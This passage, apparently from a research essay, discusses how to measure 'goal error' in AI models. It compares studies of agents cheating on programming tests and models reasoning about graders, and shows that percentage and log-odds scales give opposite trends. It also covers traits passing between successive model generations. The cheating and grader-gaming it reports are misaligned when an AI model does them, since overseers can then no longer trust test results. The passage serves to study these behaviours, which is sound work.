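Climate scientists can measure warming in degrees and compare any two periods, but goal error has no accepted scale. Vaid counts how often agents cheat on one type of programming problem, and Chen and colleagues calculate how far a model has moved towards a perfect benchmark score. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of tasks, because the same model may reason about graders in one setting and not in another. Nobody knows how to convert these measures into a common unit.

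Even for a single behaviour, the answer can depend on the scale used. Suppose three successive models cheat in 2%, 4% and 7% of tests. In the toy model, each increase is *a* times the one before. The increases are 2 and 3 percentage points, so *a* is 1.5 and the error is running away. Højmark and colleagues report some of their results in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of how often something happens to how often it does not. On that scale the increases are 0.71 and 0.59, so *a* is 0.83 and the error is levelling off.

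Researchers could still learn something by training a chain of models, each on the output of the one before, and giving them all the same tests. With imprecise tests, they would need more than three generations to tell an a of 0.9 from an a of 1.1. They would also have to test for more than the original trait. In the experiments with shades of red, testing for vermilion alone might make the trait appear to die out when the student had actually switched to another red.
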